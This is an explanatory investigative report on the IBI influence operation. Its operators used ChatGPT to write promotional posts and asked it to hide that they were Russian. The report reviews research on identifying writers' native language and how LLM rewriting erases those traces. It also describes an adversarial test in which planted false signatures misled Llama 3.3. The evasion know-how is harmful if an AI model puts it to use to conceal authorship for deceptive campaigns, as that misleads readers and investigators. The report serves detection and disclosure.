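Native-language identification means inferring a writer's first language from text written in a second one. Teachers can use it to give learners better feedback, and forensic linguists use it to narrow down who wrote an anonymous text. Researchers have worked on automating it since about 2005. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) was the first paper to test GPT-4 on the task. GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's first language for 91.7% of the essays in a standard set of exam essays by speakers of 11 languages. When prompted for reasons, it listed spelling errors, sentence patterns and directly translated phrases.

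A newer method uses the fact that a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, put a sentence before each essay stating that an English learner with a particular first language had written it. They then measured how probable the model found the essay. For a candidate language $L$, the score is

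$$S(L)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid c_L, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the essay's $t$-th word or part of a word, $T$ is their total number, and $c_L$ is the introductory sentence naming the language. They repeated this for every candidate and chose the language with the highest score. An essay with few articles, for example, should seem less surprising to the model if the introduction names a first language that has none. The difference between two languages' scores approximates what forensic scientists call a log-likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better the evidence fits one hypothesis than another.

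With the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the method was right for 96.0% of 900 exam essays and 92.0% of 450 essays from an online learning platform. Both sets covered nine languages, so random guessing would have been right about 11% of the time. The researchers first masked names of people and places so that the model could not rely on clues such as a mention of Istanbul.

Those results would be hard to match on a Substack comment. Accuracy generally rose with text length, often most steeply between 50 and 150 words, and many comments are shorter than 50 words.

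An investigator can get around this by joining many comments from one account. Nicholls and Alperin (2025) did this with Reddit comments in *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models*. Two models they trained on such comments chose the writer's native language from five options correctly 79% and 92% of the time. The samples averaged about 1,200 tokens, or very roughly 900 words. This approach assumes that one person wrote all the comments, which might not be true of an account in an institute's name.

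None of these tests included Russian speakers. The languages in them mostly come from the standard set of exam essays, which contains no Russian.

### What remains after a language model rewrites a text

*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, tested how editing a text affects attempts to identify the writer's first language. It again used 450 learner essays, 50 for each of nine first languages, averaging 193 words. Each essay was edited in four ways. Human experts made minimal corrections for one version, and a specialized program did the same for another. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the other two. In one, it corrected the grammar with no limit on how much it could change, and in the other, it rewrote the essay to sound natural while keeping its meaning and tone. Two larger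 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, then tried to identify the writer's first language from the original and edited versions.

| Version of the essay | GPT-4o, correct | Qwen3.6-Plus, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Minimal correction by experts | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Minimal correction by a program | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Free grammar correction by GPT-4o mini | 64.9% | 44.0% |
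| Full rewrite by GPT-4o mini | 28.7% | 25.3% |

GPT-4o's score fell by less than five percentage points after minimal correction, so most of the useful information came from something other than plain mistakes. The full rewrite removed much more of that information, but it was also a far heavier edit, differing from the experts' corrected version by about 54 word changes per 100 words.

In one essay, a Hindi speaker kept opening sentences with "As we know" and used phrases like "to live well in this world". Both habits survived the free grammar correction, and GPT-4o still guessed that the writer's native language was Hindi. The full rewrite removed most of these clues, and GPT-4o then guessed Chinese.

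An accuracy of 28.7% is still well above chance, but accuracy varied widely by language. GPT-4o was right about 48% of the rewritten essays by Spanish speakers, 46% of those by Hindi speakers and 40% of those by Chinese speakers, but averaged only about 21% for the other six languages. Even the Spanish figure may overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o tended to answer "Spanish" when unsure. Qwen3.6-Plus did the same with Chinese.

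GPT-4o also remained overconfident. After the full rewrite, it gave its answers an average probability of 56%, about twice the share that were right. An investigator who asked a chatbot where a polished post's author came from could easily get a definite but wrong answer.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, studied more proficient writers. They trained two models on 1,600 scientific abstracts and tested them on 1,200 abstracts from computational linguistics. The abstracts came from eight groups: American and British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They inferred each writer's group from names and employers, so some labels may be wrong.

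They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it. On abstracts published by 2015, one of the models scored 0.726. It scored 0.462 on GPT-4o's rewrites of the same abstracts and 0.372 on rewrites by Google's Gemma 3. The second model's score fell from 0.715 to 0.528 on GPT-4o's rewrites and to 0.569 on those by another language model, Qwen3. The scores for rewritten abstracts are averages over three instructions, which ranged from light proofreading to a full revision for fluency.

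More seems to have survived here than in the fully rewritten essays, perhaps because some of the editing was light or because the models had special training for the task. The subject may also have helped, since an abstract about Korean grammar is still about Korean after it has been polished.

GPT-4o's rewriting also shifted the abstracts toward American English. One model correctly classified only 11% of the older British abstracts after rewriting, down from 56%, but slightly more of the American ones. This shift would have suited the IBI operators, because American-sounding English attracts no attention on LinkedIn or Substack and would not seem strange from an institute in Tel Aviv.

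Traces of writers' native languages were already fading before ChatGPT. On abstracts that Utami and Sasano had not rewritten, the first model's accuracy fell from 73% for those published by 2015 to 65% for 2016 to 2022 and 63% for 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was clearly larger than chance variation would explain. It coincided with the arrival of much better machine translation, although changes in the papers' topics may have contributed.

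Neither study shows how well the IBI operators hid their native language. No Russian speakers took part, and the researchers asked the models simply for correct or fluent English. The operators asked ChatGPT to conceal their native language, which might remove more traces of it. On the other hand, the researchers applied each edit once to a whole text, while a real user may reject some changes or put a favorite phrase back in.

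### Polishing a draft and writing from a Russian prompt

Both studies started with English text written by people, but the IBI operators may have given ChatGPT only a topic, a link or a Russian draft.

The rewriting studies apply fairly directly when an operator gives ChatGPT an English draft, because ChatGPT is then correcting a learner's mistakes, such as missing articles and misplaced prepositions. When the operator gives it only a short instruction in Russian, there is no English to correct. The operator still chooses the subject and perhaps the argument, but ChatGPT chooses nearly all the words. Less of the operator's language should therefore survive than in a rewritten draft, though neither study tested this.

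When an operator's Russian draft is translated, the operator has already settled the order of the argument, the images and often the length of the sentences. Linguists call the traces that translation leaves "translationese." According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), even simple programs can reliably tell translated text from native text, and can often identify the original language.

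Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a program on speeches from the European Parliament to distinguish original English from human translations. It was 99.36% accurate, using features like sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of small words such as "of". The passages were about 2,000 tokens long, and the program would probably be less accurate on something as short as a LinkedIn post.

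They also tested text that two language models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3, had written from scratch. It showed some signs of translation in every language tested, but more in German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto than in English, possibly because these models rely partly on English internally even when the prompt is in another language. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, an English comment written from a Russian prompt may show very little Russian influence, while the German posts for Lahme Ente might have read slightly like translations from English.

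This makes it harder to see why the operators needed their instruction. They may have been pasting in Russian drafts and noticed that the translations still sounded Russian. They may equally have added the instruction as a precaution without checking whether it helped. Someone who knows English only moderately well would also struggle to judge the result, because a learner would miss the remaining clues.

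The instruction was also a clue for OpenAI that readers of the posts never saw. Many honest users, including job applicants who fear prejudice, ask for English that sounds native, but a request to hide that the writer is Russian is much more specific.

### "The Svetofor coalition"

The best-known language mistake in the case was in an article about Germany on IBI's website. It shows that the campaign did not extend its concealment to the pages it was advertising. The mistake is not evidence that ChatGPT failed to follow the instruction, because the site's articles did not come from ChatGPT.

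The article referred to "the Svetofor coalition". The phrase probably arose as follows:

1. From 2021 to 2024, Social Democrats, Free Democrats and Greens governed Germany together. Their party colors are red, yellow and green, so Germans called the government the *Ampelkoalition*, from *Ampel*, "traffic light".
2. Writers in Russian translated the image. The Russian for "traffic light" is *svetofor* (светофор), and the nickname often appears as "coalition 'Svetofor'", with a capital letter and quotation marks.
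3. Someone put a Russian text through a translation program. The program translated the word for "coalition" but apparently treated "Svetofor" as a name, and only changed its letters from Cyrillic to Latin.
4. The English article therefore had "the Svetofor coalition", where an English journalist would have written "the traffic-light coalition".

OpenAI considered it exceptionally unlikely that an English or German speaker would think of this word. German sources would have used *Ampel* and English ones "traffic light", so the word makes sense only if the text went through another language or the writer was thinking in one.

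OpenAI described that language only as Slavic, noting that a number of Slavic languages use the word "svetofor". The spelling suggests Russian, since Ukrainian has *svitlofor*, Bulgarian has *svetofar*, and Czech and Serbian have *semafor*, while *svetofor* is the Russian form.

Machine translation is the most likely explanation but not the only one. The students in *RILEC* made the same kind of mistake by hand when they wrote "cassa" and "stadion". A Russian speaker writing directly in English might have made this one too, although they could have found "traffic light" in any dictionary. Either way, the mistake points to the Russian language but doesn't show which country the writer was in.

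Other sentences that OpenAI quoted from the site also read like translations, though OpenAI did not comment on their language. The report on Germany refers to the country as "it" in one sentence and "she" in the next: "And she needs politicians whose first loyalty is to the German people". *Germaniya* is feminine in Russian, and a program that translates one sentence at a time can easily turn the Russian pronoun into "she". This is weak evidence by itself, because some English writers still call countries "she".

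The report on France contains a stranger phrase, saying that Macron's years in power produced the result that a manager from the Rothschild bank "must have given". In English, "must have given" expresses a guess about the past. The writer evidently meant that such a manager was bound to produce that result, which in Russian is *dolzhen byl dat'*, literally "had to give". A translation program that misread the verb would produce the odd English. An experienced editor would notice this at once, but a spelling or grammar checker would probably accept the sentence.

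### The "American Observer" profile

The second conspicuous failure was on Telegram. The profile of the channel "American Observer" promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

"Unhackneyed" is a real word, but hardly any American would use it to advertise a news channel. They would usually say "fresh". The word may have come from translating Russian too literally. Russian has a common adjective, *neizbityy*, that means "not trite", and a dictionary may well translate its opposite as "hackneyed". A writer could have added "un-" to that translation. This is a guess, and speakers of other languages could make the same mistake.

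"Hazzy" is harder to explain. It may be a misspelling of "hazy", but a perspective "on hazy" would still be missing a noun after "hazy". OpenAI called the phrase mysterious and did not try to reconstruct it.

OpenAI did not say who or what wrote the text beside the channel's ChatGPT-made picture. The misspelling makes it unlikely that ChatGPT wrote it, since current language models rarely misspell words. A person probably typed the sentence, or copied it from somewhere, without asking ChatGPT to check it.

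If so, the mistake was easy to avoid. ChatGPT could have corrected the sentence in seconds, and somebody connected with the channel was already using it for the logo. The operators may have thought about hiding their origins only when writing posts and overlooked the profile. Or the person who set up the channel may not have had access to the ChatGPT accounts.

### An earlier case: "Bad Grammar"

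Two years before the IBI case, OpenAI named an operation after its poor English. *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes a network from Russia that posted political comments on Telegram about Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. Its operators used OpenAI's models to debug code that would post automatically, and then to generate replies in Russian and English, which they published through at least a dozen Telegram accounts.

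The English comments were written as if by Americans from both sides of politics, and sometimes two of these invented people gave opposing opinions under the same post. Good English mattered much more for these personas than for IBI, because frequent mistakes with "the" would make a supposed lifelong American voter hard to believe, while an institute in Israel can plausibly employ people who write imperfect English.

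The Bad Grammar network nevertheless posted ungrammatical English repeatedly. OpenAI did not explain why a network that used its models made so many errors. The operators may have edited the output, written some comments themselves or given the models poor instructions. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), its overview of five operations from the same month, OpenAI said that AI let all of them, including Bad Grammar, produce text with fewer language errors than the operators could have managed alone.

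Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in an interview reported by KQED that the operations were "mixing" human writing with AI writing. Some of the 2024 operations also published messages in which OpenAI's models refused a request, a mistake no human writer would have made. Those messages revealed the use of AI but not the operators' nationality.

Bad Grammar's mistakes were in the comments themselves. In the IBI case, the mistakes that OpenAI pointed out were in the surrounding material, and a reader of the LinkedIn post would have found "Svetofor" only by following the link and reading the article on Germany. The comparison cannot show that ChatGPT had become better at hiding that the writers were Russian, because OpenAI did not test the two operations' posts in the same way.

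### Fluent English as evidence of authorship

Investigators could once treat good English as modest evidence that a writer wasn't foreign. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of posts by native speakers are fluent, but only 30% of posts by Russian operators are. A native speaker's post is then three times as likely to be fluent as an operator's. If ChatGPT raises the operators' share to 90% as well, fluency no longer helps investigators tell the two groups apart.

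Some mistakes are still useful evidence that a writer was Russian. Almost nobody except a Russian speaker, or a program translating from Russian, would write "the Svetofor coalition". An operator could plant such a phrase to incriminate someone else, but that seems unlikely in a campaign that also told ChatGPT to remove signs of Russian. Ordinary mistakes, such as missing articles, are less useful because speakers of many languages make them.

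A cover story can also mislead software that identifies a writer's native language. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) added false signatures to exam essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. A typical signature had a common Spanish name and the address of a language school in Madrid. Llama 3.3's F1 score fell from 96.5 to 24.6 out of 100, even though the researchers had told it to ignore such information.

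Deleting names and places solved that problem. It did not help when the researchers instead added a stereotyped remark, such as one about drinking espresso at the bar, and the score remained at 28.3. Asking separate copies of the model to each examine one feature, such as grammar or vocabulary, made the answers much steadier but less accurate on unaltered essays. The score was about 73 with or without the false hints.

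IBI's Tel Aviv address is the same kind of hint as the school in Madrid. If an investigator asked a chatbot who wrote an IBI post and included the account's profile, the chatbot might base its answer on the profile. A model or a person may also guess that a Russian wrote a post because it praises Moscow, when the author is actually a German who knows no Russian.

When ChatGPT polishes a post, it may also change the opinions in it. In an experiment with 100 participants, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of a language model moved essays from a clear position toward neutrality. When asked only to edit finished drafts, models changed the argument as well as the style. An investigator who looks for a writer's habits of reasoning may therefore find some of the model's habits too.

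An outsider can infer little about an author's native language from a fluent comment alone. It is better to look at text that nobody thought to polish, such as channel descriptions, image captions, older posts and linked pages, but a mistake there still has to be connected to the people who wrote the posts. For "American Observer", OpenAI could make part of that connection because the same ChatGPT user had requested the logo and the summaries. A Telegram reader could not have seen those requests, only what appeared to be an American news channel with a very strange description.

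## How the investigation went from social media posts to a fake institute

OpenAI could read the operators' prompts in its own records and the finished posts on public platforms. The posts promoted IBI's website, where much of the evidence against the institute was already public.

### From the posts to the website

OpenAI wrote that the case "began as an investigation into AI-generated social media posts". It did not describe the investigation step by step, but its report supports roughly this sequence:

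1. The operators generated posts and replies with ChatGPT. OpenAI describes this from its own data.
2. OpenAI found those posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. It reports the result but not how it searched.
3. The posts promoted IBI's articles or linked to its website. OpenAI describes this too. It does not say that its investigators reached the site by following the links, though they probably did.
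4. The investigators examined the site. They noted the experts it listed on 17 July 2026 and checked 36 articles, the latest from May.
5. They read the country reports and looked at the index. The report does not show whether they did this before or after checking the articles.

By the end, OpenAI thought that IBI, not the posts, was the core of the operation.

It is unclear what prompted OpenAI to investigate. Ynetnews reported that security teams had traced AI-generated posts back to the accounts that produced them. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported the reverse order, with the campaign coming to light after OpenAI had identified the accounts. Both versions are consistent with OpenAI's sentence, and both outlets may have been paraphrasing it.

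Whether the posts or the ChatGPT accounts were noticed first affects how much the ChatGPT records contributed to uncovering the campaign. If someone noticed strange posts first, the campaign was already detectable from outside OpenAI, and the records confirmed a suspicion. If OpenAI noticed the accounts first, perhaps because of the instruction to hide that the writers were Russian, only OpenAI could have started the investigation that way. OpenAI has started from outside leads before, when information from Meta prompted its original "Stop News" investigation.

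### Why OpenAI could connect a prompt to a post

When a user asks ChatGPT for a LinkedIn post, OpenAI knows the prompt, the answer, which account asked and when. An investigator can search the web for an unusual sentence from the answer. If the same sentence appeared on LinkedIn shortly after the answer, it almost certainly came from ChatGPT.

OpenAI has not published its search technique. This is the simplest method it could have used, but it may have used a different one. Its earlier reports show that it looks beyond its own service. In the "Helgoland Bite" case, OpenAI said "off-platform investigations" had confirmed that generated text appeared on a Telegram channel. In its 2025 report on "Stop News", OpenAI traced the operators' videos to YouTube.

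A match between ChatGPT's output and published text is more convincing when the text is long and specific. Forty words of commentary on migration policy are very unlikely to appear twice by chance, but a match on "Read our new analysis" proves nothing. Matches are also harder to find when an operator rewrites the output. Several matches are much stronger evidence than one. If a dozen answers from the same ChatGPT account all appear on IBI's pages, it hardly matters that a few of them are generic.

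LinkedIn has less information. It receives the finished text and information about the account that posted it, but plain text normally carries no record of the tool that produced it. AI-writing detectors can only estimate whether AI wrote a text, and an AI-written advertisement for a think tank is not suspicious because real think tanks publish them too. LinkedIn could not see the Russian prompt or the instruction to hide the writer's native language. It also could not see that a ChatGPT user who promoted IBI had requested logos for political Telegram channels.

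OpenAI, by contrast, could see one person preparing material for several platforms but not who logged in to publish it.

### The 36 articles

Of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked, all linked to IBI's listed experts, 34 were copies of texts from elsewhere on the internet.

The company did not explain how it chose the 36 articles or how many such articles the site contained. If it chose them at random from a large number, the usual 95% confidence interval for the overall share of copies would be about 81% to 99%. If the investigators picked articles that already looked suspicious, the true share could be much lower. Even then, the 34 copies would be hard to reconcile with the institute's claim to publish original research.

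OpenAI also did not say what the other two articles were. They may have been original, or they may have been copied from sources the investigators did not find.

The 94% plagiarism figure applies only to articles linked to experts, not to the whole website, because the sample excluded the country reports.

OpenAI wrote that some of the copied articles were years old and that others named the wrong authors, but it did not count either group. Some press reports did not distinguish between copying an article and crediting it to the wrong author. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that all 34 were "misattributed to other authors", and Ynetnews wrote that the site had republished them "under misleading or false attribution".

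Quiroz-Gutierrez's reporting includes an article that does not fit his description. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. IBI listed her as an expert and offered the article for download. IBI therefore seems to have named the right author, but it also implied a connection with her that Aaronson said did not exist. It is unclear whether OpenAI's sample included this article.

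IBI's claim of "full source attribution" could be a reasonable defense of a page like Aaronson's if the page also named the original publisher and the publisher allowed copies. It doesn't defend the two articles that OpenAI discussed in detail.

### Yunas Samad, Kate Howell and Kate Hooper

One of them was about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a large program of Chinese-backed roads, power plants and other projects in Pakistan. IBI's site credited it to a professor at the University of Nottingham who specializes in South Asian politics. OpenAI found the original at Cambridge University Press, which had published it on 7 July 2025. The author was Yunas Samad, a professor emeritus at Bradford University.

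Few readers would have questioned this attribution, since the supposed author studies the same region. OpenAI did not name the Nottingham professor or say whether that person knew about the attribution.

The other article was about migration governance. IBI's site dated it 21 January 2026 and credited it to Kate Howell, whom it presented as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute in Washington. The real Kate Howell is a professor of food science at the University of Melbourne. Her IBI page used the same photograph as a 2017 page that advertised the professor as a speaker. The Migration Policy Institute had published the original article in April 2025 under the names of Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper.

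IBI must have copied the two originals, because both had appeared by early July 2025, when IBI's web address still led to a parking page.

OpenAI thought the operation wanted authentic articles to make the site look legitimate, but also wanted to hide where they came from. That explains the Samad case fairly well but the Howell case less well, because Howell's page points readers to the true source by mentioning the Migration Policy Institute. The page combined Hooper's employer with Howell's name and face, so it looks more like someone confused two people called Kate. Whoever built it may have meant to list Hooper and searched for the wrong surname.

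Even if the wrong name was a mix-up, the page was not honest. With the right name, it would have presented Hooper as one of IBI's experts, and there is no evidence that she had agreed to that. But the case points more to careless, high-volume copying than to a careful plan to disguise each source.

Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that by 27 August, two days after OpenAI's report, someone had changed the author's name on the site to Kate Hooper. He did not mention the other two authors, so they may still have been uncredited. Hooper did not immediately respond to his questions. The correction shows that the people running the site were following the coverage and could edit pages quickly, but it does not show where they were.

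Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that two of IBI's listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before IBI existed. Several of the living experts on the list denied any involvement, as did UNICEF, which IBI called a partner.

### How the Burke Sovereignty Index works

The index is supposed to measure how freely a government can make decisions, carry them out and stick to them when other countries penalize it. According to *The Burke Index* (2026), a contributor's article published in International Business Times almost three weeks after OpenAI's report, dependence on foreign suppliers does not count against a country if it could replace them within a reasonable time, but dependence on one supplier with no alternative does, because that supplier can use it to apply pressure.

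This is a sensible idea, and a genuine research institute could build an index on it. IBI's version has seven indicators for each of seven areas of sovereignty: political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and military.

Foreign Policy Blogs' *Measuring Sovereignty in an Age of Strategic Illusions* (2026), an admiring article from March, describes the scoring. Each area receives between 0 and 100 points, so a country can reach at most 700. The points come partly from statistics published by organizations such as the World Bank and UNESCO and partly from experts' ratings, and the result is the mean of the two. Written as a formula, a country's total is

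$$T=\sum_{a=1}^{7}\frac{D_a+E_a}{2}$$

where $D_a$ is the score from the data in area $a$ and $E_a$ is the experts' score for the same area. If this reading is right, half of every total depends on what the experts answered.

The index gave the United States 650.9 points and China 649.1, and a small change in the experts' ratings would have changed which country came first. Those ratings count for half the score, so China needed 3.6 more points from the experts to close the 1.8-point gap. That is about half a point in each of the seven areas, on a scale of 100.

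Outsiders cannot check those opinions. Šlerka found that IBI's methodology page listed the indicators and data sources and described how the index combined statistics with ratings. The page did not include the experts' answers or explain in detail how IBI turned each figure into a score.

The second omission, the rules for converting data into scores, matters as much as the first. The article on Foreign Policy Blogs gives the American mathematics result on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, as 469 points. If an index converts PISA results to a scale of 0 to 100 and treats 300 as the worst result and 600 as the best, 469 becomes 56. If it uses 0 and 500, 469 becomes 94. These limits are invented, but a real index has to choose some, and the choice can affect the score more than the data does. Without the conversion rules, nobody can tell how the United States scored 95.4 for cognitive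 sovereignty even though the article describes its mathematics result as below average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Accounts also differ on how many experts took part. IBI claimed just over 100 in all, while Foreign Policy Blogs put the number at more than 100 "per component", which could mean several hundred. Some of the people IBI listed as experts had never heard of it, so even a precise number would mean little without the names and answers of those who filled in a questionnaire.

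*The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), posted on the American Political Science Association's preprint server in May, describes the index more cautiously. It calls the results "heuristic estimates" and the pilot scores "illustrative rather than externally replicated". That description is fair, since no outsider can reproduce the numbers, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim on Foreign Policy Blogs that a gap of 1.8 points should "fundamentally reshape the debate in Washington".

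IBI probably released the full ranking in December 2025. In *Behind the Rhetoric of Sovereignty*, a Jewish Exponent opinion piece, a self-described IBI expert announced that a list of all UN member states would appear "this December". By late January, Foreign Policy Blogs' *When Small Countries Take Technical Sovereignty into Their Own Hands* (2026) was citing the index.

### A ranking that put the United States first

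OpenAI called the index the campaign's most notable feature and said its purpose was to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries. The top of the ranking seems at odds with that purpose. According to Šlerka, the United States came first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth.

Ynetnews reported that the index gave lower scores to Western countries "including the United States, Germany and France". This is wrong about the United States but right about Germany and France, at least compared with Russia, since neither made the top four.

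Fourth out of nearly 200 is still a flattering result for Russia, which ranked ahead of Britain, Japan and every member of the European Union. A ranking with Russia first would have aroused suspicion immediately, but Šlerka remarked that this one does not look like propaganda at first sight. It is not known whether IBI arranged the order for that reason.

The index's definition of sovereignty may partly explain the scores, even if nobody tampered with the figures. The index does not try to assess how democratic a country is. Foreign Policy Blogs attributed China's 90.8 points for political sovereignty partly to "centralized decision-making", and the United States' 87.8 to polarization, government shutdowns and declining public trust. China's score for informational sovereignty, 93.2, was based on a closed national internet that Western platforms had not penetrated. By these standards, a government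 gains points for keeping foreign media out and loses them for open political conflict. Judging by how the article explains China's scores, Russia would probably benefit from the same standards.

The openly political message was in the country reports. OpenAI found that some compared two countries, while others covered only one, especially a critic of Russia's war in Ukraine such as France or Germany. It described the reports as "typically critical, veering into the polemic".

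In the report on the United States, even first place could serve this purpose. The report described President Trump arriving in Beijing with the "No. 1 sovereignty index in the world" and leaving after steps that amounted to "a voluntary reduction in autonomy". The high score made the supposed loss look worse, and the first-place ranking made it harder to argue that IBI was biased against the United States.

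In the report on Germany, the index's vocabulary became political demands. According to the report, the country needed "real military sovereignty, not dependence on American bases", and politicians loyal to the German people instead of to company boards in New York. The first demand follows fairly naturally from an index that counts dependence as weakness, but the second has nothing to do with the official statistics behind the scores.

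Some of the comparisons criticized two countries at once. One of IBI's titles called Slovakia and Italy "Hostage-Countries" of the European Union. *Greece vs. England* (2026), published on Foreign Policy Blogs rather than IBI's site, used the same format and concluded that "neither deep integration nor dramatic withdrawal guarantees genuine independence". On this view, neither Greece inside the EU nor Britain after leaving it was truly sovereign. OpenAI did not mention the Foreign Policy Blogs articles or connect them to the ChatGPT accounts.

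A post linking to one of IBI's reports could stay neutral because the index supplied a number that seemed to come from research, and the report included the opinion readers were meant to form about that number.

### What ChatGPT did not make

OpenAI's two denials, about the articles and the country reports on IBI's website, do not cover every other part of the institute.

| Part of the campaign | Did ChatGPT make it? |
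|---|---|
| Posts and replies promoting IBI | Yes, those that OpenAI identified |
| German posts on Lahme Ente | Yes, but OpenAI did not give their share of the channel's content |
| Logos for a dozen Telegram channels | Yes |
| Articles on IBI's website | No |
| Country reports | No |
| Scores and method of the index | OpenAI did not say |
| Experts' profiles and the design of the website | OpenAI did not say |

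Near the end of its report, OpenAI wrote that the operators "only used ChatGPT to produce isolated promotional posts". This leaves out the logos, summaries and German posts that OpenAI itself had described, so it is better treated as a loose summary than as a literal statement that would settle the last two rows of the table.

The denial about the 34 copied articles has stronger evidence than the one about the country reports. Anyone can compare the articles with originals that have named authors and earlier dates. The reports have no known originals, so that denial depends on OpenAI's records. A company can more easily show that its models wrote something than that they didn't. A search for an English report could miss text that ChatGPT wrote in Russian and another program then translated. Still, OpenAI had access to the operators' accounts, and a request for a long report on France would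 have been hard to overlook.

The Insider, Ynetnews and the summary line above Brandt's analysis therefore wrongly attributed the institute's content to ChatGPT. The analysis itself is closer to OpenAI's account because it describes AI as a tool for promoting what the campaign had built.

The institute borrowed its authority from real scholars, whose names and articles it used, and from an index whose figures looked official. The misunderstanding that AI manufactured this authority may come from a hurried reading of OpenAI's conclusion, which described AI as "a supporting tool within a broader effort to manufacture authority".

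The bans took away a tool for advertising the institute, but more than a week after OpenAI announced them, Brandt noted that the institute's website was still online and publishing. If ChatGPT had been writing the site's content, the bans might have interrupted it.

### How a minor use of AI exposed the institute

OpenAI ended its report by noting that even a supporting use of AI can lead to the exposure of a broader operation. The website supports this. Much of its deception was visible without access to ChatGPT, and anyone could have pasted a sentence from the migration article into a search engine, or looked up Shlomo Avineri and found that he was dead. Yet the site had hosted articles for most of a year, and OpenAI knew of no earlier report identifying the campaign.

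The campaign might have been discovered even if the operators had written their own posts. A scholar might have come across a stolen article, or Meta might have noticed the accounts that advertised IBI. Either discovery would have revealed a dishonest think tank with an address in Tel Aviv, but not necessarily a link to Russia, because the clues in the public material, such as "the Svetofor coalition", pointed to the Russian language but not to a country. OpenAI had the operators' account records and Russian prompts only because the operators wanted help with some advertisements.

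## What Meta and reporters found, and who may have run the institute

Unlike OpenAI, Meta had records of the Facebook and Instagram accounts that promoted IBI. Reporters had neither company's data, but they came closer than either to identifying the people behind IBI by writing to its supposed experts, looking up registrations and reading leaked files from Moscow.

### Meta's takedown

After reviewing OpenAI's information, Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta's rule against this applies to both domestic and foreign networks, even if everything they post is accurate. Meta also found that this network originated in Russia, but that was not its reason for removing the accounts.

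Meta agreed with OpenAI that the institute was the center of the operation. It said the operators used the Burke Sovereignty Index to argue that some countries were losing sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU. Otherwise, the two companies described rather different campaigns.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook, LinkedIn | Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, TikTok, YouTube, X |
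| Audience | Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye | Western audiences, mainly in France |
| AI-made material | Posts, replies, logos and summaries | Invented people with photos and videos |
| False scholarship | Real articles copied onto IBI's website, some under the wrong names | Invented papers by invented authors on research-hosting sites |
| AI tool | ChatGPT | Not named |

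Most of these differences probably come from what each company could see.

The attempt to reach France through Facebook and Instagram is harder to explain, because OpenAI said that most of the generated comments were in English and singled out only one other language, German. The material aimed at France could have come from human writers, another company's model or ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI did not describe. It could also have been in English, since Meta did not specify the language.

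Meta published threat indicators for the network on GitHub, a site where programmers share files. These are technical identifiers, typically web domains and account addresses, that other investigators can search for in their own data. They are useful here because Meta cannot remove anything from TikTok or Telegram.

### Invented analysts and invented papers

The network's Instagram accounts posed as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. Their profile photos were AI-generated, and the same nonexistent people talked to the camera in short videos. Meta calls such accounts "full-stack synthetic personas" because AI supplies several layers of the false identity.

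A profile photo alone gives a suspicious reader little evidence that the person is real. A video of the same face speaking is much more reassuring, and until recently making one would have required an actor. Ordinary Instagram users don't carry out forensic analysis, which Meta said could still identify AI-generated video in most of the cases it reviewed.

Investigators call the supporting material that helps a false identity survive a check "backstopping". IBI could backstop the personas. A reader who doubted an analyst on Instagram could look up the institute and find a website, a Tel Aviv address and an index covering nearly 200 countries. The analyst in turn made the institute appear to have a staff. These personas were far more developed than the seemingly ordinary users in OpenAI's report.

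Meta did not name the AI tools used to make the photos and videos, so nobody can attribute them to ChatGPT. Using AI does not by itself connect the personas to the banned ChatGPT accounts either, since Meta found some form of generative AI in every influence network described in its report.

The operators also posted fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting platforms. The scholarship on IBI's own website, by contrast, was mostly real, though sometimes falsely attributed.

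Many research-hosting sites let authors upload papers before review, which helps honest researchers share results quickly. An uploaded paper gets its own page and a date, and academic search engines may list it beside genuine work. Someone who finds it there may cite it without visiting IBI's website or learning that the author does not exist.

It is unclear who or what wrote these papers. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT did not produce the articles covers IBI's website, not papers on other sites. Meta included "research articles" in a list of AI-generated material used to make such personas look credible, but the list ends in "and/or graphics", so it does not establish that AI wrote the papers in this case. Meta named none of the papers, authors or platforms. *The Sovereignty Gap*, a preprint that discusses the index, is not necessarily one of the fabrications, because a real researcher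 could have trusted the index.

### The supposed experts and partners

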